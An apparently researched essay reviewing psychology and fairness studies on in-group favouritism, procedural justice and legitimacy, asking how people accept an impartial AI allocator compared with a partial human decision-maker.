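# When an AI decides more impartially than the people it serves: perceived unfairness and legitimacy

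## What an impartial decision takes away, and what makes a decision legitimate

Schools, employers, banks and public agencies allocate scarce places, jobs, loans and hours of care. For most of history, people made all of these decisions, and people tend to give members of their own group more than others with an equal claim, which psychologists call in-group favouritism. Designers can build an artificial intelligence (AI) system to decide impartially, giving no weight to whether an applicant belongs to the majority or to the same group as whoever runs the process.

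People do not always welcome impartial decisions. Boston's school district, for example, dropped an algorithm's new timetable after parents protested. An impartial AI loses legitimacy relative to the human procedure it replaces when people accept its decisions less readily, comply with them less or stop using the service. Some of these people may have lost an advantage. Others may think a decision-maker should put its own people first, whether or not they benefit themselves, and others would object to any machine making the decision. The reason matters because a remedy for one objection may not address the others. For example, showing an applicant how the software works does not restore the chances she had under the old procedure.

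### Favouritism from trivial labels

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own side. He described his first results in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). *Minimal Group Effect*, a textbook chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned them to groups at random, but privately told each participant that their answers had put them in, say, the "overestimators" or the Klee group. Each participant then used a booklet of payoff tables to divide money between two other people.

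Those two people were just code numbers with a group label. Tajfel and Turner (1979) stress in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that participants could award nothing to themselves, never met the recipients as group members, and had no quarrel with the other group. They favoured their own group anyway, even when this meant its members got less money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a participant can give 12 to a member of her own group and 14 to a member of the other, or else 9 and 5. The first choice leaves both recipients better off, but Tajfel's participants leaned towards choices like the second, where their own side gets less but still gets more than the other. But Tajfel and Turner also report that fairness had a strong influence on the choices.

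Gerard and Hoyt raised the concern in 1974 that participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority, when asked afterwards, had any idea of the hypothesis, and that these few did not always act on it. Tajfel also replied that the bare mention of groups could just as well have prompted participants to split the money evenly, or to work together to get as much as possible out of the experimenters, so their readiness to compete still needs explaining. He allowed that this readiness might belong to "our culture", and later work gives that caveat some support. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 20-country study from 2025 in which Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found favouritism in every country, though its strength varied. They also report a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton of four decades of experiments, in which reminding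 people of egalitarian values reduced the effect and reminding them of loyalty increased it.

Why people favor their own group is less settled than it was. Tajfel and Turner proposed that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, question whether this favoritism requires groups. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, each participant chose a painting, estimated a number of dots or tossed a coin. They then learned one other person's choice, estimate or toss, and assigned that person money. Nobody mentioned groups, but participants gave on average 43.1% more to a person whose answer or coin toss matched their own.

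This fits poorly with Billig and Tajfel's 1973 finding that openly random sorting into groups produced more discrimination than similarity between individuals did. Perhaps a shared group label strengthens a bias that similarity alone has already started. In the University of Sydney's press release about the newer experiments, *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), Deschrijver calls their implications for preventing discrimination "highly speculative". That seems right, because experiments with small sums in a laboratory cannot show how biased an admissions officer would be when a real place is at stake. But the results do make it hard to believe that favouritism needs malice, or any motive beyond a sense that the other person is similar.

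### Twenty places

Suppose 100 equally qualified applicants, 50 of them from the decider's own group, compete for 20 places. A decider who favours that group gives it 14 places and everyone else 6. An impartial decider gives each group 10.

| | Places with favouritism | Success rate | Places with impartiality | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider's group (50 applicants) | 14 | 28% | 10 | 20% |
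| Other applicants (50) | 6 | 12% | 10 | 20% |

Deciding impartially doesn't add any places. The favoured group's chances fall from 28% to 20%, a drop of more than a quarter, and the other applicants' chances rise by the same 8 percentage points. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a claim to this kind of favour, but the people whose chances fall suffer a real loss either way.

Nobody can tell exactly who bears the loss, either. Impartiality raises the number of people in the decider's group who fail to get a place from 36 to 40, and all 40 can suspect that they would have got in under favouritism. Four more of the other applicants get in, but none of them can tell that they owe their place to the change. So the people with a grievance may well outnumber the people who lost a place, while the people who gained one have little reason to speak up.

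### Three meanings of "impartial"

An algorithm can be impartial by ignoring group membership, by producing equal outcomes across groups, or by making errors at equal rates across groups, but it cannot always do all three at once.

Ignoring group membership among 100 equally qualified applicants amounts to a lottery, which gives each group 10 places on average. But chance alone produces a split of 12 to 8 or wider in about 45% of draws, and gives the decider's group 14 or more places in about one draw in 25. An algorithm that aims for equal outcomes must select the same share of each group, which fixes the split at 10 and 10. To do that, it must use group membership, which a blind algorithm ignores.

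When some applicants are suitable and others are not, the algorithm should wrongly reject the same share of suitable people in each group and wrongly accept the same share of unsuitable people. Computer scientists call these equal error rates "equalized odds", and they call equal outcomes "demographic parity". *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) gives both as examples of the formal criteria that dominate research on algorithmic fairness.

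A little algebra shows why equal error rates and equal selection rates conflict. If a share *p* of a group is suitable, and the algorithm accepts a share *t* of the suitable applicants and a share *f* of the unsuitable ones, it selects *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of the group. Equal error rates require *t* and *f* to be the same for both groups, so the two selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of the other are suitable, and the algorithm accepts 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants in both, it selects 56% of the first group and 44% of the second. The selection rates are equal only if the groups have equal shares of suitable people, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the algorithm accepts suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate, as a lottery would.

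Ignoring group membership can also lead to unequal error rates, even between groups that are equally suitable. Suppose 80% of the suitable people in one group hold a certain certificate and only 50% in the other do, perhaps because the course costs money. An algorithm that selects certificate holders without looking at group membership rejects 20% of the suitable people in the first group and 50% in the second.

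The claim that a system is impartial is incomplete unless the speaker says which meaning of "impartial" they intend, since people affected by the system may have another in mind. Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a system can satisfy its formal criterion and still seem unjust, because people judge it by their own picture of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. Their framework is at an early stage, and they offer this as a hypothesis to test. It is plausible, because few rejected applicants will ever calculate an error rate.

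### The right to decide, and the belief in it

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or procedure is, whatever its actual merits. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has that right, whatever people believe.

Perceived legitimacy and normative legitimacy can exist without each other. An admissions office might give every applicant a courteous interview and then hand 14 of the 20 places to its own group, as it had always planned. If the applicants go home content, the office has perceived legitimacy, but the courtesy adds nothing to its normative legitimacy. A properly appointed office that runs an honest lottery could have every right to decide and still face a revolt. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of three decades of research,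 warns about the first case, because people care so much about dignified treatment that authorities can use it to manipulate them.

Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, since no authority can force every decision through. The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that fair procedures lead people to see an authority as legitimate, which in turn leads them to accept its decisions. James Gibson objected in 1989 that people call a procedure fair because they already accept the institution. In survey data from 1987, he found a correlation of 0.42 between procedural fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and a negligible 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that Tyler's causal chain would produce this pattern, because it predicts a correlation between fairness and acceptance of 0.42 times 0.15, or about 0.06. MacCoun finds Tyler's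 interpretation sound but thinks causation almost surely runs in both directions. If he is right, an AI system that people already think should not be deciding could get little credit for following an excellent procedure.

### Why people care how a decision is reached

Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is reached, rather than of what each person receives. Researchers separate people's judgements of it from outcome favourability, which is whether the decision goes for or against the person judging. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, cites hundreds of studies in which perceptions of fairness were distinct from how favourable or satisfying people found the outcome. MacCoun reports on a set of United States federal court cases in which litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair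 they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

Procedure matters most when nobody can check the result. *Social Justice and Social Movements* (Tyler and Smith, 1995) traces this idea to the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker. Jurors seldom have conclusive evidence of guilt or innocence, so the best assurance that a verdict is right is that the trial was fair. Procedure matters even more in allocating the 20 places, because the 100 applicants are equally qualified and there is no correct list of winners, so people can defend the decision only by defending how it was made.

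In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria that people use to judge whether a procedure for sharing things out is fair:

- consistency, across people and over time
- suppression of bias
- accuracy of the information used
- correctability, meaning some way to reverse a bad decision
- representativeness, meaning that the process reflects the concerns of those affected
- ethicality, or keeping to accepted moral standards

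Impartiality, in the sense of ignoring group membership, means suppressing bias. Software that applies one rule to everybody will usually be consistent too. But an impartial system can still be inaccurate, or give a rejected applicant no way to get a mistake corrected. People can therefore call an impartial AI unfair for reasons unrelated to favouritism, and by Leventhal's criteria they may be right.

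People seem to want voice most, meaning a chance to be heard before the decision. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its crowded courts by requiring arbitration for car-accident claims of up to $15,000. The hearings were simple, and neither side had to accept the result. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the scheme, recounts that cases then took longer and more of them ended in a hearing. Few would have gone to trial without the scheme, because most would have settled privately, but under it the share that did so fell from 92% to 45%. When asked why, litigants on both sides rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money.

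Thibaut and Walker, who began this line of research in the 1970s, argued that people want a voice because they want control. They distinguished decision control, the power to settle the outcome, from process control, the power to choose what evidence and arguments the decider hears. Two people bargaining have both kinds. In an adversarial trial, where each side presents its own case, the parties give up decision control but keep process control. If an official investigates as well as judges, they give up both. American students who compared such procedures, with all legal labels removed, mostly judged the adversarial one fairest. Thibaut and Walker thought people want process control because it helps them influence the outcome. People who cannot decide a case can still make sure the judge hears their best points.

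Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988. People infer where they stand in a group from how its authorities treat them, so they look for signs of neutrality, trustworthiness and, above all, respect. Being heard is one of those signs, so it should please people even when it doesn't change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in an experiment published in 1990. Participants who learned that they could give their views, but that the views would not affect the decision, still judged the procedure fairer than participants who had no say. This result is hard to explain by control alone, and MacCoun judges that the control account of voice has held up less well than the findings it was meant to explain. He also reports that fair procedure matters more to people who identify strongly with the group the authority represents than to those who identify with a minority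 and only weakly with the wider society.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about an AI that allocates places. If applicants mainly want control, a system that takes in and uses their own evidence should satisfy them about as well as an officer who does the same. If standing matters, they also want respect from someone able to give it, and it is far from obvious that software can. On Lind and Tyler's account, members of the favoured group may find impartial decisions harder to accept. Neutral treatment is supposed to reassure people that they are full members of the community, but these applicants were used to warmer treatment and may take its absence as a demotion.

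### Separating the machine from the impartiality

People may also simply prefer a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference in *Algorithm Aversion*. They noted that statistical algorithms forecast more accurately than humans, yet people who must choose between the two often choose the human. They found that people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat the human. Their explanation was that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

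Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" more broadly, for preferring a human decision-maker or adviser to an algorithm that does as well or better. This definition suits forecasts, which can be checked against what happened, but when 20 places are shared out among equals, whether an algorithm does "better" depends on the meaning of fairness one has chosen. The 2015 experiments also predate today's AI systems, and the aversion was never universal. By 2019, Logg and colleagues had found that people relied more on algorithmic advice than on human advice, particularly when they had little expertise of their own.

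Most real changes from human to AI alter two things at once, since a partial human gives way to an impartial machine. The total legitimacy cost can be split by putting an impartial human in between:

*Legitimacy cost = (acceptance of a partial human − acceptance of an impartial human) + (acceptance of an impartial human − acceptance of an impartial AI)*

The first bracket is the drop in acceptance due to impartiality, and the second is the drop due to using a machine. In an invented example, 70% of people accept the decisions of a partial human, 62% those of an impartial human and 55% those of an impartial AI. The total drop is 15 percentage points, 8 from impartiality and 7 from the machine.

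A study that compares only the partial human with the impartial AI measures just the total drop in acceptance of 15 points. Nearly all of that drop would be due to the machine if acceptance of the impartial human were 69%, and nearly all would be due to impartiality if it were 56%. It could even be 75%, in which case people would like impartiality, but their dislike of the machine would lower acceptance by 20 points and more than cancel the gain. An organisation facing the 69% case might keep the impartial rule and put a person in charge of applying it, but this would achieve almost nothing in the 56% case. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if their study includes an impartial human.

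An average 8-point drop in acceptance from impartiality could combine a 20-point drop among the favoured half of the applicants with a 4-point rise among the rest. The estimated effect can also depend on whether the switch to an AI or the switch to impartiality comes first. Suppose that 60% would accept an AI that played favourites. Replacing the person with that AI would lower acceptance by 10 points, and making the AI impartial would lower it by another 5, for the same total of 15. The two orders give different estimates whenever people mind favouritism more, or less, in software than in a person, so a study needs to include an AI that plays favourites to detect this. The results also depend on what "acceptance" measures. MacCoun describes a 2002 survey of Californians by Tyler and Huo in which fair treatment by police and courts was much more strongly associated with accepting their decisions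 (a coefficient of 0.32) than with complying with them (0.06).

A favoured applicant may object to an impartial human decision-maker because she is sorry to lose an advantage, or because she sincerely believes that decision-makers owe something to their own people. Her questionnaire answers could be the same in either case. Onlookers are not competing for a place, so if they also prefer a decision-maker who favours their own group, self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

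## When onlookers want a decision-maker to favour its own

Psychologists test whether people value favouritism for its own sake by asking them to judge decisions in which they have no stake. Participants read a short story about someone who helps or rewards one person rather than another, then rate the decision-maker. Their ratings depend a good deal on who the decision-maker is. They tend to think worse of a man who passes over his cousin to help a stranger, but better of a professor who does much the same thing.

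### Passing over a cousin

*In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) reported four studies, with scenarios that ranged from life-or-death choices to everyday ones. In the first three, participants rated someone who acted impartially as less morally good than someone who put a person close to them first, and they rated the impartial act as less moral too. They seem to have taken impartiality as a sign that the person lacked empathy and compassion. But in the fourth, participants accepted a breach of loyalty as moral if it had a strong enough justification.

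McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, looked more closely at what people object to by running five online experiments in the United States, with between 193 and 388 participants in each. In one story, John notices a woman moving into a flat down the hall and helps her carry her furniture. In one version she is a stranger, and in another she is a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In other versions both women are moving in, and John helps only one of them. The researchers used long-lost relatives so that any effect would come from kinship itself, not from friendship or a favour owed.

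When only one woman needed help, the 209 participants in the first experiment rated someone like John as slightly more morally good for helping a stranger (6.27 on a seven-point scale) than for helping a cousin (6.07). When both women needed help, participants rated him higher for choosing the cousin (5.35) than for choosing the stranger (4.91).

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. The first gap has a *d* of 0.17 and the second 0.38. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.38 means that a randomly chosen rating of the man who helped his cousin is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the man who helped the stranger about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. When both women needed help, the preference for helping the cousin appeared in all five experiments. The small bonus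 for helping a lone stranger was less reliable, although it did appear in the pooled data.

Participants also thought worse of someone who stayed at home playing video games when a cousin needed help than when a stranger did (*d* = 0.34 in the fourth experiment, with 305 participants). But they much preferred a man who helped a stranger instead of his cousin to one who left his cousin to struggle and helped no one (*d* = 0.99). People who pass over family to help a stranger therefore get less credit for helping, but they still get some.

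Anyone allocating the 20 places has to choose between people, as John does when he has two new neighbours, so an impartial allocator can't earn the extra approval John gets for helping a stranger who is his only new neighbour. But John is also a poor example of impartiality, because he picks the stranger over his relative for no stated reason. An impartial man might have tossed a coin or carried half of each woman's furniture. Participants may have been judging a snub to a relative, which is harsher than giving a relative no special weight.

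Expectations about favouritism start early. Researchers study infants' expectations by measuring how long they look at an event, assuming that they look longer at what surprises them. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, used this method with 120 nine-month-olds and found that they expected an experimenter to split two cookies equally between two similar puppets. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* cites a 2018 paper in which Bian and colleagues found that 17-month-olds expect whoever is sharing things out to favour their own group when there is not enough to go round.

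Surprise is weak evidence of disapproval, though. An infant who has mostly seen people look after their own could be surprised by an impartial person without minding. McManus and colleagues separated surprise from disapproval in adults. Beliefs about obligation explained more of the moral ratings than anything else they measured, even after they allowed for how common and how expected participants thought each act was. So at least some adults seem to think people *should* put family first, as well as expecting them to.

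### A fair decision and a good person

These experiments mostly asked whether the decision-maker was a good or trustworthy person. People answer differently when the question is about fairness.

Niemi, Wasserman and Young (2017), in *The behavioral and neural signatures of distinct conceptions of fairness*, gave 110 online participants 24 stories set at work, at school, in families and in leisure time. In each story, somebody shared something out by following a standard procedure, returning a favour or responding to need, or for an unstated reason. One person or group always did better than the others, so only the reason varied. Participants rated the people who followed a procedure as the fairest. The reason for the allocation accounted for about 43% of the variation in fairness ratings, after setting aside differences in how generously each participant rated.

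Participants found giving according to need as praiseworthy as following a procedure, though less fair. They rated returning a favour lower on both measures. Ratings of fairness and praise were strongly correlated for allocators who returned favours (0.82), but less so for impartial ones (0.49). People can evidently call an impartial decision fair without much admiring whoever made it.

In a second study, Niemi and colleagues asked 100 participants what they thought had guided each decision. Participants saw impartial allocators as relying more on standard procedures and less on emotion, and found it easier to judge that these allocators had done the right thing. Seeming to lack feeling counted against impartial people in Hughes's scenarios, but it did not obviously harm how participants judged the impartial allocators here.

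Children seem to make a similar distinction. In *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation*, researchers sorted 4- to 9-year-olds into arbitrary groups, much as Tajfel had done with teenagers, and let them decide whether to give another child a resource or throw it away. The children were impartial when the issue was fairness but favoured their own group when it was care.

People could therefore rate an impartial decision as fair while seeing the person who made it as cold. None of these ratings directly measures perceived legitimacy, because participants can think John should have helped his cousin whether or not they think he had the right to choose.

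### The same choice in an official role

In their fifth experiment, McManus and colleagues randomly assigned 388 participants to read stories about either private life or roles that call for impartiality. In one of the stories about such roles, a professor named Debbie receives emails from two students who each ask to meet on her only day off to talk about graduate school. One student is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter. Debbie arranges to meet only one of them.

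In private life, people who chose the relative scored 5.33 out of 7 for moral goodness, and people who chose the stranger scored 4.56 (*d* = 0.64). In roles like Debbie's, those who chose the stranger scored higher, at 4.65 compared with 4.30 for those who chose the relative (*d* = 0.28). Trustworthiness ratings changed in the same way.

People who chose the stranger scored about the same in both settings, but those who chose a relative scored a full point lower in an official role than in private life. The comparison is rough because the two settings used different stories, but it suggests that onlookers penalise officials for favouritism more than they reward them for impartiality. If so, an impartial AI in an official role would get credit mostly for avoiding favouritism, and might get none from people who hadn't noticed favouritism in its human predecessor.

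Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, compared people's preferences for someone in several roles, across four studies with 2,086 participants in total. The studies covered two ideas associated with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever does the most good overall. Impartial beneficence is the idea that everybody's welfare counts equally, however close or distant they are, and instrumental harm is the idea that harming one person can be right if it helps several others. Participants preferred a friend or spouse who rejected impartial beneficence, but they had no such preference about a political leader. They also consistently favoured people who refused to do instrumental harm, and this preference was stronger than the ones about impartial beneficence.

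*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) found that people trusted impartial leaders more in two debates about medical supplies, which goes further than finding no preference for partial ones. The study included 23,929 people in 22 countries in November and December 2020. Some read that the mayor of a major city in their region had taken a side in a debate over who should get protective equipment or a new COVID-19 medicine made in their country. The mayor wanted it to go either to the country's own citizens first or to wherever it could do the most good. In trust ratings from 8,793 people across these two debates, impartial mayors averaged 4.51 on a seven-point scale, and mayors who put citizens first averaged 3.98.

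The researchers also asked participants to vote for one of two people to take charge of $87.89 that others had donated to the children's charity UNICEF. Participants knew that the winner could keep some or all of the money. Of those who voted after reading about one of these two debates, 60% chose the person who had argued for impartial sharing. The estimate fell to 50% when the researchers adjusted for voters' backgrounds and their own opinions on the policy, so some of that lead may have come from people voting for someone who agreed with them. The task may also have favoured that person, since someone who would send medicine abroad seems trustworthy with a donation to an international charity.

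These participants were not quite onlookers, because they lived in the country that would have lost its priority. This makes their trust ratings more informative. The people who judge John have no tie to his cousin, but here the partial leader was offering to favour the participants' own group, and on average they still trusted the impartial leader more. However, the arguments for impartiality appealed both to equal concern and to doing the most good, and participants may have liked the second more than the first.

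The same experiment included three debates about instrumental harm, such as whether younger patients should get scarce ventilators first because they were more likely to recover. Leaders who argued for the greater good in these debates scored 1.60 points lower on trust than leaders who refused to sacrifice anyone's rights or protection, a loss three times the size of the gain from impartiality. A hospital system that ignored nationality could therefore still lose trust if it ranked patients by how much they would benefit.

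### Algorithms that favour a group

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 US residents similar questions about software. In one experiment, with 598 participants, an algorithm trained on past human decisions recommended which job applicants to interview. In the other, with 595, it recommended which defendants to release on bail before trial.

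The researchers then randomly assigned participants to different descriptions of the algorithm. Some read that it treated people with similar qualifications or criminal records equally, whatever their demographic group. Others read that it prioritised groups that had historically suffered discrimination, and still others that it prioritised historically advantaged groups. The rest read nothing about groups. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness on a scale from 0 to 6, as well as its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it. The table gives the differences in fairness ratings.

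| What participants read | Hiring: gap from equal treatment | Bail: gap from equal treatment | Hiring: non-White minus White | Bail: non-White minus White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats groups equally | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Favours marginalised groups | −1.22 | −1.99 | +0.26 | +0.79 |
| Favours privileged groups | −2.11 | −2.24 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| Nothing about groups | −0.67 | −1.14 | +0.16 | +0.22 |

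In both experiments, participants gave the highest ratings to the algorithm that treated groups equally, above even the one whose treatment of groups they were told nothing about. The only statistically significant difference in the table between White and non-White participants was in the bail experiment, where non-White participants rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups 0.79 points higher than White participants did. White participants in that experiment rated the algorithm that favoured privileged groups 0.43 points higher than non-White participants did, but that difference could be due to chance.

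For hiring, fairness ratings varied with participants' politics. The most conservative participants rated the algorithm that favoured the marginalised about as fair as the one that favoured the privileged. With each step towards the liberal end of a five-point political scale, the rating of the algorithm that favoured the marginalised rose by 0.42 points relative to the other, and the most liberal participants rated it roughly 1.5 points higher. Lima and colleagues found a similar pattern for bail, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

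They summarise these results by saying that liberals (on hiring) and racial minorities (on bail) rated algorithms favouring the marginalised as positively as algorithms that treated groups equally. Their fairness estimates don't support this. In the hiring experiment, equal treatment's 1.22-point lead is nearly the same among conservatives and liberals. In the bail experiment, the figures imply that non-White participants still rated equal treatment about 1.4 points fairer. Groups do disagree about how far favouring the marginalised falls short of equal treatment, but every political and racial group seems to have rated equal treatment fairest.

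Fairness ratings also depended far more on what the algorithm did than on who was judging it. The algorithm's behaviour accounts for 19% of the variation in ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, measured against the variation left unexplained. Differences in how political or racial groups reacted account for about 2%, where they appear at all. Gender made no reliable difference overall, though men rated the equal-treatment hiring algorithm 0.65 points fairer than other participants did, a result worth checking in a larger sample.

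Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about favouring the marginalised because they disagree about who is marginalised. More than four in five participants named racial minorities as marginalised, but liberals were more likely to do so, and White participants in the bail experiment were less likely. Some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination before they saw the algorithm, but this made no significant difference to how they rated any of the algorithms.

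Participants may have been reacting partly to the wording, which said that the algorithm "was found to be" prioritising a group, as if someone had discovered a hidden flaw. They might have judged an employer more favourably if it had openly adopted the same priority as a policy and given its reasons.

### Which role an AI fills

Onlookers seem to want friends and relatives to favour their own, but officials to be impartial. If they carry these expectations over to software, their reaction to an impartial AI will depend on the role they think it fills. They may want an assistant that negotiates someone's rent to put that person first, yet object if a school's admissions system favours the head teacher's friends.

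The algorithm experiments support the part of this that concerns official decisions. Participants judged decisions about whom to interview or release, and they clearly disliked favouritism towards the privileged. This is some reassurance for an office that lets an impartial AI allocate its 20 places, since onlookers would probably approve of the impartiality even if they disliked the machine. But Lima and colleagues did not include a human decision-maker, so their results can't show whether people hold software to a stricter or looser standard than a person. They propose comparing human and algorithmic affirmative action as a next step.

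There is much less evidence for the personal half. None of the algorithms in those experiments worked on behalf of anyone in particular, and what people think about kin may not apply to algorithms. John owes his cousin something because they are related. An algorithm has no relatives, so any duty it has to favour someone would have to come from who owns it, who pays for it or whom its makers meant it to serve, and the experiments on John and Debbie did not test such ties. People may also judge software differently. Even if they mark down an impartial friend for seeming to lack compassion, they may not mark down software that they never expected to be compassionate. They might equally distrust it from the start, as some people distrust AI moral advisers.

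Even a human official's role can be ambiguous. A town's housing office is expected to be neutral between two residents, but when an outsider applies, residents may see the office as their own representative. The pandemic experiment is the closest to this case, and its results were less decisive than those for hiring and bail. Impartial leaders gained about half a point of trust, but their lead in the vote disappeared after adjustment. Everett and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to other roles, such as medical workers. An AI that allocates housing or hospital beds could therefore win approval for being impartial among residents but lose some of it if it treats outsiders the same way.

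A direct test would describe the same choice to everyone and vary whether a person or an AI made it, whether the decision-maker was acting for one party or for the public, and whether it showed favouritism. If onlookers' preferences reversed between the two roles for AIs, as they do for people, designers would have good reason to settle whom a system serves before deciding how impartial to make it. If they did not reverse, people may want all software to be neutral, even software that negotiates their rent for them.

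## How people judge an impartial decision that costs them an advantage

Onlookers, who have no stake in the result, mostly approve of officials who treat groups equally. An applicant from the favoured group does have a stake, because an impartial decision lowers her chance of getting one of the 20 places from 28% to 20%. She may object beforehand, if asked who should decide, or afterwards, once she knows whether she got in. People often give conflicting answers at these two points, partly because they are thinking about different things each time.

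### Choosing a decider in advance

In 2022 management researchers published three online experiments in which people chose whether a human or an AI should decide about them. In the first, 119 participants imagined that they had applied for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced human resources manager would judge their application and one where an AI system would. They rated which procedure was more impartial on a slider from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI), and the average answer was +4.18. Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, by an average of 2.68 points.

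Participants who expected a human manager to improve their chances can't all have been right. If both companies have the same number of jobs to fill, a manager can improve some applicants' chances only by reducing other people's. One participant wrote that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Thibaut and Walker would have called this a wish for process control, the chance to put one's own case. Nearly all of those who chose the AI (93%) gave its lack of bias as their reason. Those who turned it down may have done so because they couldn't win it over, because they disliked machines or because they hoped a human would be partial to them.

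The second experiment made the partiality explicit. Its 369 participants considered four decisions, about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and a loan. For each, they could choose an AI that ignored demographic characteristics or a human who favored people with certain ones. The researchers told some participants that they had the favored characteristics, told others that they lacked them, and did not tell the rest either way.

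When the human was biased in their favour, 63% of people chose the human over the AI, compared with 19% when the human was biased against them. Among those who did not know the direction of the bias, 37% chose the human. That is close to 41%, the midpoint of the other two figures, so people seem to have treated an unknown bias as about equally likely to help or hurt them, rather than avoiding it just because it was a bias.

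The AI was the same in every version, so the 44-point gap must come from the direction of the human's bias. But no version offered an impartial human, so the 63% combines people who wanted to keep an advantage with people who wanted a person to decide.

A human manager who was openly biased in participants' favour was turned down by 37% of them. That manager attracted a smaller share of participants than the unknown manager in the first experiment, whom 76.7% chose. The samples and wording differed, so this comparison is rough, but one possible explanation is that some people don't want to win through favouritism.

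In the third experiment, 318 participants imagined being a retail manager who was either highly respected or looked down on in their profession. They then chose whether a department store's manager or an AI should interview them for a new job. Only 19.3% of the high-status group chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of the low-status group. Most of the low-status group still chose the human, even though they had reason to expect a less favorable reception. Besides expecting more bias, the low-status group felt less qualified and less experienced than the other candidates, which could have affected how they felt about either interviewer.

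All three experiments date from before ChatGPT, and nobody in them stood to gain or lose anything.

### A stranger or an algorithm

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports a similar test with real money, in which expected favouritism made almost no difference. The researchers recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Everyone first picked the nicer of two paintings, a trivial choice of the kind Tajfel had used. Most participants then earned tokens in three ways: winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers put them in pairs, and each person said whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, a random draw decided whose choice counted.

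The human was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told to be fair. In one version of the experiment, everyone could see which painting the others had preferred, so a participant could tell whether the human shared her taste, her partner's or both.

Chugunova and Luhan had asked 506 people in the UK and Germany what would be fair in each situation, and the algorithm picked among their answers at random, in proportion to how many people had given each one. For instance, when one person had 100 tokens from counting zeros and the other had none, 76% of those surveyed left the tokens alone and 22% split them equally, so those were the algorithm's chances of doing each.

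The algorithm made a separate draw for each kind of token, so it could split the tokens that someone had worked for but let a lucky partner keep everything from the coin toss. That combination fits none of the usual ideas of fairness. Such inconsistent decisions made up 13% of the algorithm's total, compared with 3% of the humans'.

Participants chose the algorithm 63.4% of the time when the human shared their taste in paintings but not their partner's, 64.6% when the human shared only their partner's taste, and 63.3% when nobody could see anyone's preference.

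The most likely explanation is that a shared taste in paintings is too slight a reason to expect favouritism. Participants in the 2022 experiment read that the human was biased, whereas these students saw only that a stranger liked the same picture, and the stranger had nothing to gain from favouring anyone. Tajfel showed that people do favour others on such slight grounds, but those who depend on the decision may not expect it. The human deciders in Hamburg showed no sign of favouring people who shared their taste, so the students had no need to expect it. The null result is also imprecise, because about 250 choices in each situation are enough to rule out a gap of 44 points but not one of 5.

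However, participants had noticed the labels. When they rated the decisions later, those who could see the labels gave scores about a third of a point lower than those who could not, on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction. The possibility of favouritism seems to have bothered people without changing whom they chose.

Most participants may have chosen the algorithm for reasons that had little to do with impartiality. They knew that it would apply the judgements of several hundred people, while the human was one anonymous person with unknown ideas about fairness. Someone might sensibly trust the crowd more, and might have trusted a large jury just as much. However, participants who disliked risk were no keener on the algorithm than anyone else, which counts slightly against this explanation.

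Participants who had earned more than their partner by counting zeros or solving the puzzle tended to prefer the human decision-maker, by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points. Those who had won the coin toss did not, though they had as much to lose as the puzzle solvers. Perhaps people trust a person to recognise that they deserve what they have. If so, this would matter for admissions, where applicants from a favoured group may sincerely believe they earned their better odds.

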